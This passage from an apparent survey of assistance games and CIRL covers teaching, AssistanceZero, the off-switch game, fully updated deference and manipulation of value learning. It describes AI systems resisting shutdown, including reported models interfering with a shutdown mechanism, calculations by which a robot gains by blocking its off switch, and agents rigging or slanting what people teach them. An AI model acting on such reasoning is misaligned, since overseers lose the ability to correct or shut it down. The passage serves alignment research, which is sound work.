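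If the robot learns that the human has switched to this rule, its best responses stay the same, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that expert demonstrations are not always the best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations. Their theorem does not establish how much teaching helps in general, and in this example the gain is small. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total from 69 to about 69.27, and a robot that knew θ from the start would raise it only to 69.28.

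### A teacher on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a larger effect in a simulated navigation task. In the first half of each game, a simulated human steers a robot around a grid, starting in the middle. In the second half, the robot starts from a random square and collects reward by itself. Each square's reward is a weighted sum of features that peak at known points, and the robot estimates the weights with maximum entropy IRL.

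The "expert" human takes the route with the most reward, which usually means going to the best square and staying there. The robot learns where that square is but little else. The "teacher" works out which feature counts the robot would expect from someone with the true weights, and chooses a route that balances reward against closeness to those counts. In the published example, the teacher visits both good areas on the map, and the robot infers the rewards across the whole map much more accurately.

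The comparison covered 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with either three or ten features. The teacher did better on every measure, including the robot's regret, which is the value it loses by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. The differences were far larger than chance would produce.

Another test varied how reliable the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected some mistakes. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the human's route, and one that expects perfection cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that have the same best route.

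No people took part in the experiment, and the teacher was an algorithm that knew exactly how the robot would learn. The experiment therefore measured how much a good teacher helps a robot learn, but didn't test whether people can teach that well.

### Robots that expect a lesson

The robot on the grid still interprets the lesson as ordinary, slightly noisy behaviour. It would learn more if it knew that the human was trying to teach. Psychologists call behaviour that aims to inform "pedagogic", and call a listener who asks why the speaker chose this signal "pragmatic". Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, put both into CIRL by changing the Boltzmann formula to

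P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ, θ) ∝ exp(βQ(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)),

where b is the robot's current belief about θ. Q now includes the benefit of improving that belief. A careful detour round the lawn has a high Q while the robot is unsure about the lawn, and loses its extra value once the robot knows. The robot applies Bayes' rule with the same formula. This is circular, since the human's choice depends on how the robot will interpret it and the robot's interpretation depends on how the human chooses. Fisac and colleagues find a solution in which the two agree, working backwards from the end of the task.

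They tested it on a simulated kitchen, where the robot has to help cook one of four recipes without knowing which. The team scores only if it makes the right dish. The table gives the share of successful games.

| Simulated human | Robot running IRL | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

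In a simpler two-recipe game, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes the human wants salad. On the second turn, the human does nothing. Someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the pragmatic robot infers that the human wants soup. A robot using IRL fails to infer this from the same pause.

Finding such solutions took a lot of computation, because the imaginary coordinator has to consider every possible rule for the human. With three actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid this. The human knows θ, and at each stage of the calculation the algorithm already has a candidate plan for the robot, so it can compute the human's best action for each θ directly and discard all the other rules. They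 proved that this still finds the optimal solution. In a cooking game with three recipes and two ingredients, it cut the computing time from 395 seconds to about a tenth of a second. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory.

The same change lets the simulated human make mistakes, provided the algorithm knows their probabilities. Malik and colleagues varied both the human's behaviour and the robot's assumptions about it, and found that success depended heavily on whether the human taught the robot. Teams with a pedagogic human made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even when the human was only Boltzmann rational. When the human ignored the robot's need to learn, success fell to about 70% for a rational human and 40% for a Boltzmann-rational one. A small pilot study, which they describe as very preliminary, suggested that real people do teach when they work with a robot.

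### Agreeing on a code

Teaching also requires the human and the robot to agree on what the human's actions mean. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a red and a blue button and a robot that can fetch a red or a blue object. Using the blue button to request the blue object is a solution to this game, but so is using it to request the red one, if both players expect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof uses a coordinator that picks one code and gives it to both players, but they acknowledge that nobody can do this with real people.

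In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell explains why this matters for safety. If people can type, one optimal solution is for the human to write out the whole reward function in some code and then do nothing more. This conveys a great deal of information, but a small mismatch between the human's code and the robot's could lead the robot to minimise the reward. Hadfield-Menell says an arbitrary code leaves a "preference specification specification problem". Demonstrations convey less information but fail less badly, because they rely only on people roughly doing what they want, and people tend to make serious mistakes less often.

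Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that plain demonstration has a serious failure of its own. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player adds one more, starting with the human. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

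Suppose the human wants the wide shape, and the robot starts with probability b that this is so. The human places a block at the side. A person working alone on the wide shape would always do this, and a person working alone on the tall one would do it half the time, since the order doesn't matter. By Bayes' rule, a robot running IRL now believes in the wide shape with probability

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

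With b at 0.2, this is only 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human had put the first block on top, the robot would have been certain of the tall shape and finished it by putting its own block at the side. Whenever b is below 1/3, no move by the human prevents the wrong result. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality.

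One round of reasoning about the other player solves this. A human who wants the tall shape, and who expects the robot to run IRL with occasional slips, should start on top, because the robot is then more likely to finish correctly. So if the human starts at the side, the robot can infer that the goal is the wide shape. Its belief approaches certainty as the assumed rationality grows, whatever the value of b. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round gives an optimal solution in every game where each goal has its own signal and the human can signal without giving up any reward. The paperclip game doesn't qualify, because at θ = 0.49 the human gives up 0.02 in reward to signal.

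They also claim that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. That seems right for someone who knows how the robot interprets their moves. But a person who wants the tall shape and isn't thinking about the robot will start at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then confidently build the wide one. An IRL robot with b below 1/3 would get this case right.

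### Helping before the goal is clear

Most uses of IRL have two stages, learning the reward function and then acting on it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020), compares this with an assistance game, where one policy does both. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, credit Shah and colleagues with showing that an assistant that combines the two can satisfy people's preferences better. For example, if every candidate recipe needs sliced bread, a kitchen robot can slice bread while it waits to learn which recipe the human wants, and it can skip questions whose answers wouldn't change what it does. A two-stage learner doesn't plan this way because it treats asking and acting as separate problems.

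Shah and colleagues also showed that, if the human's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant is an ordinary POMDP. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used this result in *AssistanceZero* to build the first assistant for a game with a realistic number of possible goals, more than 10⁴⁰⁰ compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies.

The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human and the assistant build a house together from a plan that only the human can see. The building space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold one of ten block types, counting air. Each correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1. Some of the work, such as digging a foundation, needs hardly any knowledge of the plan, while decorations need a lot.

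Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the assistant it produced did almost nothing. Nearly every block it placed early in training was wrong, so it learned to avoid placing any. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks worked slightly better, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may earn more reward by stopping the human from acting so it can do the work itself.

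AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network uses the game's history to predict the block type at every position in the finished house and the human's next action. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of moves. The assistant was tested with a simulated human on houses it had never seen. It cut the human's actions from 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from 71% to 80%. The assistant built about 27% of the house itself.

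An assistant that works well with a simulated human may be useless to a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two used reinforcement learning to build as efficiently as possible, but they predicted people's actions badly and built far too fast. Three imitated recordings of five people over 18 games. They predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The last three combined imitation with planning, and the best finished 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. With this model, the assistant cut human actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to copy an expert human helper only cut them to 241.

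In the final test, 16 people each built a house four times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the copying assistant and with an expert human helper. AssistanceZero significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the human. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

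This is the best evidence so far that assistance games work outside toy problems. It also bears on the operator modeling problem, because Laidlaw and colleagues' human model is a neural network that predicts real behaviour and still takes θ as an input. They could train it because they gave each player the plan of the house and so knew θ for every recorded game. Nobody has recordings of people's behaviour labelled with their true values. Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending the method to chatbots, using written task descriptions or hidden software tests as θ, but the designers would still choose the goal before the simulated human pursued it.

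AssistanceZero also solves only the robot's side of the game. The human model stays fixed while the assistant trains, so it never learns a better way to teach that assistant.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study how both players could learn together without an agreed code. They play the same short game T times. In each round, the human sees a preference θ, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees the action, responds, and then sees the reward. Learning is difficult because there are so many possible joint strategies. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion.

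They give the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for this problem. The human's algorithm uses past preferences to work out a good joint strategy and plays its own half, which it rarely changes. The assistant's algorithm adapts to whatever the human does. Their average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed joint strategy would have earned. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that 63% grows no faster than about T^(3/4), or about √T if the players start with a shared table for translating sequences of human actions into strategies. Ignoring constants, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds averages about 0.1 per round without the table and 0.01 with it.

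Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63%, unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe are different are the same. This limit holds even if one planner controls both players. It applies to the worst case, so particular games may be much easier.

The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm and the assistant to see the reward after every round. The robot in CIRL, by contrast, has only the human's actions as evidence. Preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins, which excludes Soares's case of a machine that changes its operator's preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well if earlier rounds can influence later preferences.

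### What the game takes as given

CIRL gives a precise answer to part of what MIRI asked. It describes an ideal assistant the way Shannon described an ideal chess player, and explains why that assistant would learn, ask questions and pay attention to signals. But it takes as given three things that MIRI had left open.

The first is Θ, the set of candidate reward functions. Someone has to supply this set, and it has to include the true reward function, as with the pool of utility functions in Dewey's value learner. In the interview, Filan points out that a Bayesian learner can recover if its prior is wrong by a factor of two, but not if the prior leaves out the truth. Hadfield-Menell replies that many failures of real systems come from features that nobody included.

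The second is the common prior, which has a larger role in CIRL than in Bayesian IRL because the human uses it too. To choose a good lesson, the human has to know what the robot already believes. In Minecraft, a collection of houses served as the prior. Hadfield-Menell suggests fitting the prior to data for a product with many users, and making it as broad as possible for worst-case analysis. He thinks a principled general method for choosing the prior would be worth a couple of doctoral theses.

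Finally, the human in the game knows θ. This removes MIRI's problem of normative uncertainty, in which the operators cannot answer some of the machine's questions. Hadfield-Menell offers two readings of θ, and neither fits well with θ being both constant and known to the human. What people would want all things considered may be constant, but nobody observes it. A person may know what they feel like today, but that changes.

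*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) relaxed this assumption. In its model, the human repeatedly chooses among several options and learns how rewarding each one is only by trying it. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a visitor from a society without tea or coffee. A CIRL robot that saw the visitor choose tea would conclude that the visitor prefers tea. A better assistant would recognise that first choices are weak evidence of preference, and could help the visitor try both.

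Dropping the assumption makes the robot's problem much harder because, as Lawrence Chan explains in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, the robot now needs a probability distribution over the human's own probability distribution over rewards. The team could not solve this with the methods used for CIRL's small examples, so they used reinforcement learning to train a neural network as the robot, with simple learning algorithms standing in for the human.

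According to Chan, the approach "never really saw much traction" because its models were too hard to apply to large systems and yielded little theory. By 2022, AI developers had settled on a cruder method, which trains a reward model on human preferences and has no human acting alongside the machine. AssistanceZero and the results of 2026 show that both problems were more tractable than they looked, but so far only in settings where the designers know the set of possible goals.

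## Reward uncertainty as a reason to accept correction

An agent that rates outcomes by its present values has a reason to stop people from changing those values. Suppose a machine is built to make paperclips and its programmers decide they want staples instead. Reprogramming it would lead to fewer paperclips, so by its present values the machine does better to disable whatever lets them reprogram it. Soares and Fallenstein expected almost any goal to give a machine this incentive, along with a reason to deceive its operators. The argument doesn't require a survival instinct, because a machine told to fetch coffee, in Russell's example, can't do so if it has been switched off.

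Some evidence of this now comes from real systems. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave frontier language models tools, an unfinished task and an environment with an explicit shutdown mechanism. Some of the models interfered with the mechanism while trying to finish the task.

This is the corrigibility problem from MIRI's agenda. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes MIRI's 2015 definition, under which a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" despite default incentives to resist. The simplest test case is the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that lead an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, but give it no reason to press the button itself or to prevent others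 from pressing it.

Reward uncertainty seems to give a robot in an assistance game a reason to accept correction. The robot knows that it might be wrong about what the human wants, so it can treat the human reaching for the off switch as evidence that it is wrong. Soares and Fallenstein considered this idea in 2014, calling it moral uncertainty. They accepted that it could let an agent learn values, but warned that it would still "incentivize agents to resist changes to the underlying moral uncertainty framework" if the framework was flawed.

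### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. A robot has a plan that is worth U to a human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats this as a game of incomplete information, in which chance draws U and only the human knows the result. The robot has a probability distribution over U and three options:

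- act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- defer, meaning that it announces the plan and waits while the human either allows it (worth U) or switches the robot off (worth 0).

A rational human allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

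Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Then

- acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- switching off is worth 0
- deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot gains 6 by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision reveals whether the plan is good.

This works only if the robot expects the human's decision to depend on U. If lightning disabled the robot half the time, whatever the plan, the plan's value would fall from 1 to 0.5, so the robot should protect itself from lightning. A robot that models the human as one more random part of its environment will protect itself from the human for the same reason.

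### Humans who make mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, stopping good plans and allowing bad ones equally often. Deferring is worth

7(1 − ε) − 6ε = 7 − 13ε,

which beats acting as long as ε is below 6/13, or about 46%. A robot this unsure should defer even to a very unreliable human.

If the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε, so deferring is better only when ε is below about 0.02. The robot now has less to learn from the human's decision and more to lose from a mistake, even though the human is as reliable as before.

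Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a Boltzmann-rational human. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the better alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, and its slope π′(U) measures how strongly the decision responds to U. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The product |μ|P(C) is the expected loss from overruling if it happened at random. The robot defers when its uncertainty and the human's responsiveness outweigh this loss.

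Sometimes the robot should ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is almost certain about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives a similar result for a robot that estimates the human's preferences from messages. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human's rationality is limited, the robot has a reason to leave the switch on only if it is uncertain. Designers should therefore avoid machine learning models that do not account for their uncertainty. A follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), adds an explicit shutdown command to the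 messages and treats the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game.

A robot that knows nothing about the human's preferences can't pick a good plan to propose, so designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who builds a robot for unknown customers. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what its evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more plans to choose from.

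### Fully updated deference

As a robot learns, it becomes more certain of what the human wants, so its reason to defer shrinks. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved a version of this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* for a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The best possible robot follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it gradually infers the human's preferences from the orders, until it follows only the orders that are best.

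Milli and colleagues regard this loss of obedience as a benefit. For example, a car should give way to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who turns on manual driving by accident. In their simulations, with ten actions and ten features, the learning robot produced more reward for the human than an obedient one did, and its advantage grew as its obedience fell. Less rational humans eventually gained more from the learning robot, although it took longer to learn from them.

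Yudkowsky's "problem of fully updated deference", set out on the LessWrong page *updated deference*, concerns a robot that can foresee all this. The off-switch example can illustrate the argument with numbers. If the robot is 70% sure of its plan and the human errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 7 − 1.3 = 5.7. If the robot can instead block the switch, study the human until its own error rate is only 1%, and then decide for itself, the same formula gives 7 − 0.13 = 6.87. The robot therefore has a reason to block the switch while it is still uncertain, because it expects to become the better judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this possibility as a limitation of their model, in which the human's decision is the only source of information about U.

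If the robot's candidate reward functions include the true one and its human model is right, blocking the off switch is better for the human. But the robot may do the same calculation when all its candidates are wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives an example in which a machine considers only the possibilities that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the switch. If the machine has no way to learn more, shutting down may be its best option, since people know which possibility is true and will pursue it themselves. But it can instead ask what people's favourite colour is, hear "red", and cover the universe in red paperclips. It then learns nothing from the programmer's protests, because it considers only which of the three possibilities is true and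 already has its answer.

*updated deference* considers several repairs and finds a problem with each.

- Designers could make the machine believe that watching people won't reveal the true reward function. But then people's attempts to switch it off reveal nothing either, and it has no reason to defer.
- They could make people's behaviour ambiguous between the remaining candidates. But if people can do fairly well by all of those candidates at once, the machine can probably do better.
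- They could build in uncertainty that no observation can resolve. The machine will then maximise the average of its candidates, which amounts to having a fixed goal.

The page's own suggestion is an agent that believes its reasoning about its goal will be wrong however it updates, so shutting down is its best remaining option. The page compares this to a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. It gives no formal design for such an agent.

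### Errors in the prior

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a robot's incentive to obey. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

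The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because 2 and 54 are both greater than 1. Its uncertainty about θ is perfectly accurate but doesn't change its choice. θ is 1 in 5% of all games, and the human loses 50 in each of them, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since the human can't gain more than 2 in any game, the average result is negative whatever the human does. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot prefers 54 to shutting down.

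The proofs about deference don't cover this case because they assume that the robot has the right posterior over θ and knows how θ determines the reward. Carey then tries several repairs.

| Change to the robot | Result |
|---|---|
| A hard-coded rule makes it obey the button | The human can earn 0.9 on average |
| The same rule, but the robot can avoid the states where the button works | The faulty robot avoids them, and the average is negative again |
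| A large reward for shutting down | Even a correct robot shuts down, so the human gets nothing |
| Compensation for whatever it loses by shutting down | Works if avoiding the button costs something, fails if it brings a small gain |

The compensation scheme is Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference", which Soares and Fallenstein called a partial solution. It fails if, for example, the robot can find another use for the button's parts.

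Carey concludes that a shutdown button should depend on as little of the system as possible. This seems the right standard for a last resort, because people are most likely to need the button when something else has already failed. In Carey's ideal design, a small module with verified code would override the robot's actions, and the robot would have a slight incentive to keep the module even if its reward function, prior or list of actions were wrong. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework.

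A less dramatic error is to leave out something people care about. Milli and colleagues found that a robot missing such features obeys too little and can do worse than one that follows every order. They also found that adding irrelevant features makes a robot obey more than it should, though it still does better than blind obedience. Designers who want a robot to err towards obedience should therefore give it too many features rather than too few. In the same study, a robot acting on the single most likely reward function was unaffected by a wrong estimate of how rational the human is, unlike the theoretically optimal robot.

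A robot can also check itself for missing features. A robot that uses the most likely reward function should almost always agree with the first order it receives. Milli and colleagues had their robot obey the first ten orders, count how often it would have chosen to follow an opening order, and stay obedient unless this was almost always. This improved results when features were missing and did no harm later when none were. Carey's counterexample is a robot that cannot distinguish two actions and always performs the worse one. It sees the human repeatedly choose what looks to it like a single action, predicts this perfectly and passes the check. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

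*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how an agent that modifies itself could create such a gap. If it simplifies its own concepts to score well on a narrow measure, it may discard the ones it needs to represent consent or deception. Corrections that involve those concepts would then look like noise to it. Even a complete list of candidates doesn't guarantee that an agent can be corrected at every moment. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building robot had both possible shapes on its list, but it still couldn't be stopped once it became confident enough in the wrong one.

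### Russell's replies to MIRI

Russell answered the argument about fully updated deference in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. His main reply is that the paperclip example begins with an absurd prior that gives zero probability to everything except three kinds of office supplies. An assistance game should start from a weak prior and converge gradually, and the machine should never become certain of something false. Until it has learned enough, it will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

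Russell also applies the off-switch theorem to the option of staying on to learn more. A machine that plans to do nothing and keep observing should announce that plan and let the human decide, unless it already knows what the human will say. Russell sees no problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless. He also argues that a small error in the reward function need not matter, because a machine that gives people 99.9% of what they could have had is probably still far better for them than their own unaided efforts.

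Yudkowsky replies that a machine stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that, for any learning rule anyone can state today, the average of the remaining candidate reward functions would by then be far from human values, and that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. If someone did find a correct rule, the machine would be safe to leave in charge, but its makers still couldn't edit the rule.

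Russell's point about announcing the plan holds if the human is rational. It fails for the human who errs 10% of the time, because the robot expects 6.87 from learning without permission. His point about the prior is sound, but nobody knows how to check the condition it sets. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that even a very broad prior covers only uncertainty about which utility function a person has. If some values are incommensurable, the person has no single utility function, so the prior does not include the true answer.

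Yudkowsky therefore has the stronger argument on corrigibility. Uncertainty within a model gives the machine no reason to accept correction of the model itself, as Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014. But Russell is right that learning preferences is still progress, because a machine with a broad prior accepts correction on many more questions than one with a fixed goal, and a learning rule is much easier to write than a full description of human values.

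### Robots that know more than the human

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that a robot with correct beliefs may bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their example, a human asks an assistant to delete some files. The computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant obtains code that is equally likely to be written for either version, and only the assistant knows which. The table gives the value of running the code.

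| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average payoff over the four equally likely cases is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best joint strategy is for the assistant to run old code without asking and to ask only about new code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under this strategy, the human can infer from being asked that the code must be new.

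Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or letting the assistant send more messages can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, the assistant always asks when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When the human can see the full number, the assistant runs one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the average result improves from 1 to 4/3. If the assistant can report everything it has seen, it can always defer, but adding one message to a limited vocabulary can change it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

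In these examples, the human benefits when the assistant doesn't ask. But a human with less information may be unable to distinguish such an assistant from Carey's faulty robot, which also bypasses the human because it expects a better result. People who want to keep control may therefore have to accept a lower expected payoff.

### Conditions for deference, and ways to do without them

A robot that maximises the human's reward has no reason to disable its switch if these conditions hold:

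- its candidate reward functions include the true one, and its probabilities are well calibrated;
- the human's decision can still tell it something that it can't learn in another way;
- the human's error rate is below the threshold set by the robot's uncertainty;
- the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, or the robot can report it in full;
- asking is cheap.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise stresses calibration, human rationality and the lack of other sources of information. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results require human feedback to have no cost. In the numerical example with a perfect human, a robot that is 70% sure should ask if asking costs up to 6, but one that is 99% sure should ask only if it costs less than 0.2.

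Recent proposals try to secure deference without relying on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that already tries to maximise a human's utility, which is an unsolved problem. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown and neither causes nor prevents it, with an extension to cover any new agents it creates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several utility functions in strict order, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying higher-ranked ones such as obeying shutdown commands. It also proves that corrigibility and benefit to humans are logically independent, so an agent can obey every command and still do harm, or do good while ignoring everyone.

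In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses between acting alone and asking, and the human chooses whether to oversee it. The off-switch game is a special case of this game, but the AI in *The Oversight Game* defers because of the rewards it has learned from. *The Veto Variable* reports a related argument from Christiano that corrigibility may be stable if training rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown. All these proposals require designers to get something other than the prior right, such as the ranking or the training rewards. That may be an improvement, since "obey the shutdown command" is much simpler to specify than everything people might want.

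### Manipulating the learning process

A machine can leave its off switch alone and still avoid correction by controlling what people teach it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a machine that learns values by asking questions. It could get the answers it prefers by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, or slanting its questions.

His main example takes its name, Cake or Death, from a comedy sketch. An agent gives 50% probability to the view that cakes are good and 50% to the view that deaths are good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which view is right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which its mixed values rate at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will end up either baking one cake or causing three deaths, with equal probability. A badly designed agent rates both outcomes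 by its present mixed values, which gives

0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1,

so it doesn't ask. Dewey's value learner avoids this mistake by rating each future with the values that it would hold in that future. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the agent asks.

But suppose the agent has already worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking is now worth only 1, and not asking is still worth 1.5, so even an agent with the better design avoids asking. If cakes were the easier option, it would scheme to get the programmers to answer. The design fails because the agent can predict what it will come to value without already valuing it. This can't happen with beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, because anyone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them should be convinced today.

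Armstrong proposes the same rule for values and calls it conservation of expected ethics. Under this rule, no action may change the expected future probability that a given utility function is correct. The rule must also hold conditional on any fact, because the agent might otherwise avoid hearing a statement such as "the right option is whichever is harder". That statement favours neither cakes nor deaths on average, but it guarantees the agent a lower score.

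Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the rule, and suspected the rule might be too strict. He offered a cruder design that extends utility indifference to changes of values. When the agent switches utility functions, it receives a constant that cancels any expected gain or loss from the switch, so it has no reason to encourage or block the change. It also has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values, and it will sacrifice any amount of what it will later value for a tiny gain by its present values.

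In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) identify what makes a learning process safe from manipulation. They imagine a child who can ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and whose career is decided by that parent's answer. A banker earns reward more easily (10 against 1).

- If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows it, the process is *riggable*. The child picks a career by picking a parent.
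- If both parents would give the same answer, the process is *uninfluenceable*. The answer depends only on how the world is, and asking reveals it.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is *unriggable* but still influenceable. Neither parent is more likely to say "banker", but when they disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the outcome.

It isn't enough for a learning process to be unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will reverse the reward because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Riggable processes are worse, because an agent may accept a guaranteed loss according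 to every reward function it is considering in order to push the learning in one direction.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable learning process is unriggable, and that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough. They also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, by using the reward function the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy.

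An assistance game meets this condition by construction, because θ is fixed. A robot with an accurate human model gains nothing by extracting a false answer, which would only leave it less well informed. But fixing θ excludes by assumption Soares's worry that a machine might change its operator's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this possibility by letting θ vary over time and respond to the machine's actions. The same event can then be good by a person's earlier preferences and bad by their later ones. According to the paper, existing alignment methods may systematically reward questionable influence in such settings.

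The sandwich robot shows why this is hard to avoid. Its owner cares about the lawn (c = 2), so the path is worth 8.1 and the shortcut 7. If the robot persuades the owner to stop caring, the shortcut is worth 9. A robot that maximises the owner's new preferences will attempt the persuasion whenever doing so reduces that value by less than 0.9. If it sticks to the original preferences instead, it has no reason to persuade anyone, but it will also keep going round the lawn after the owner has sincerely stopped caring about the grass. To remove the incentive without tying the robot to the original preferences, designers would have to specify which changes of mind it should respect.

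## Learning a reward model from human comparisons

IRL needs someone who can perform the task, at least roughly. Nobody can demonstrate how a one-legged robot should move its joints to do a backflip, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgements to train a reward model that predicts which outputs people prefer, then trains a policy to score well on that model.

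### From comparisons to a policy

The procedure has three steps.

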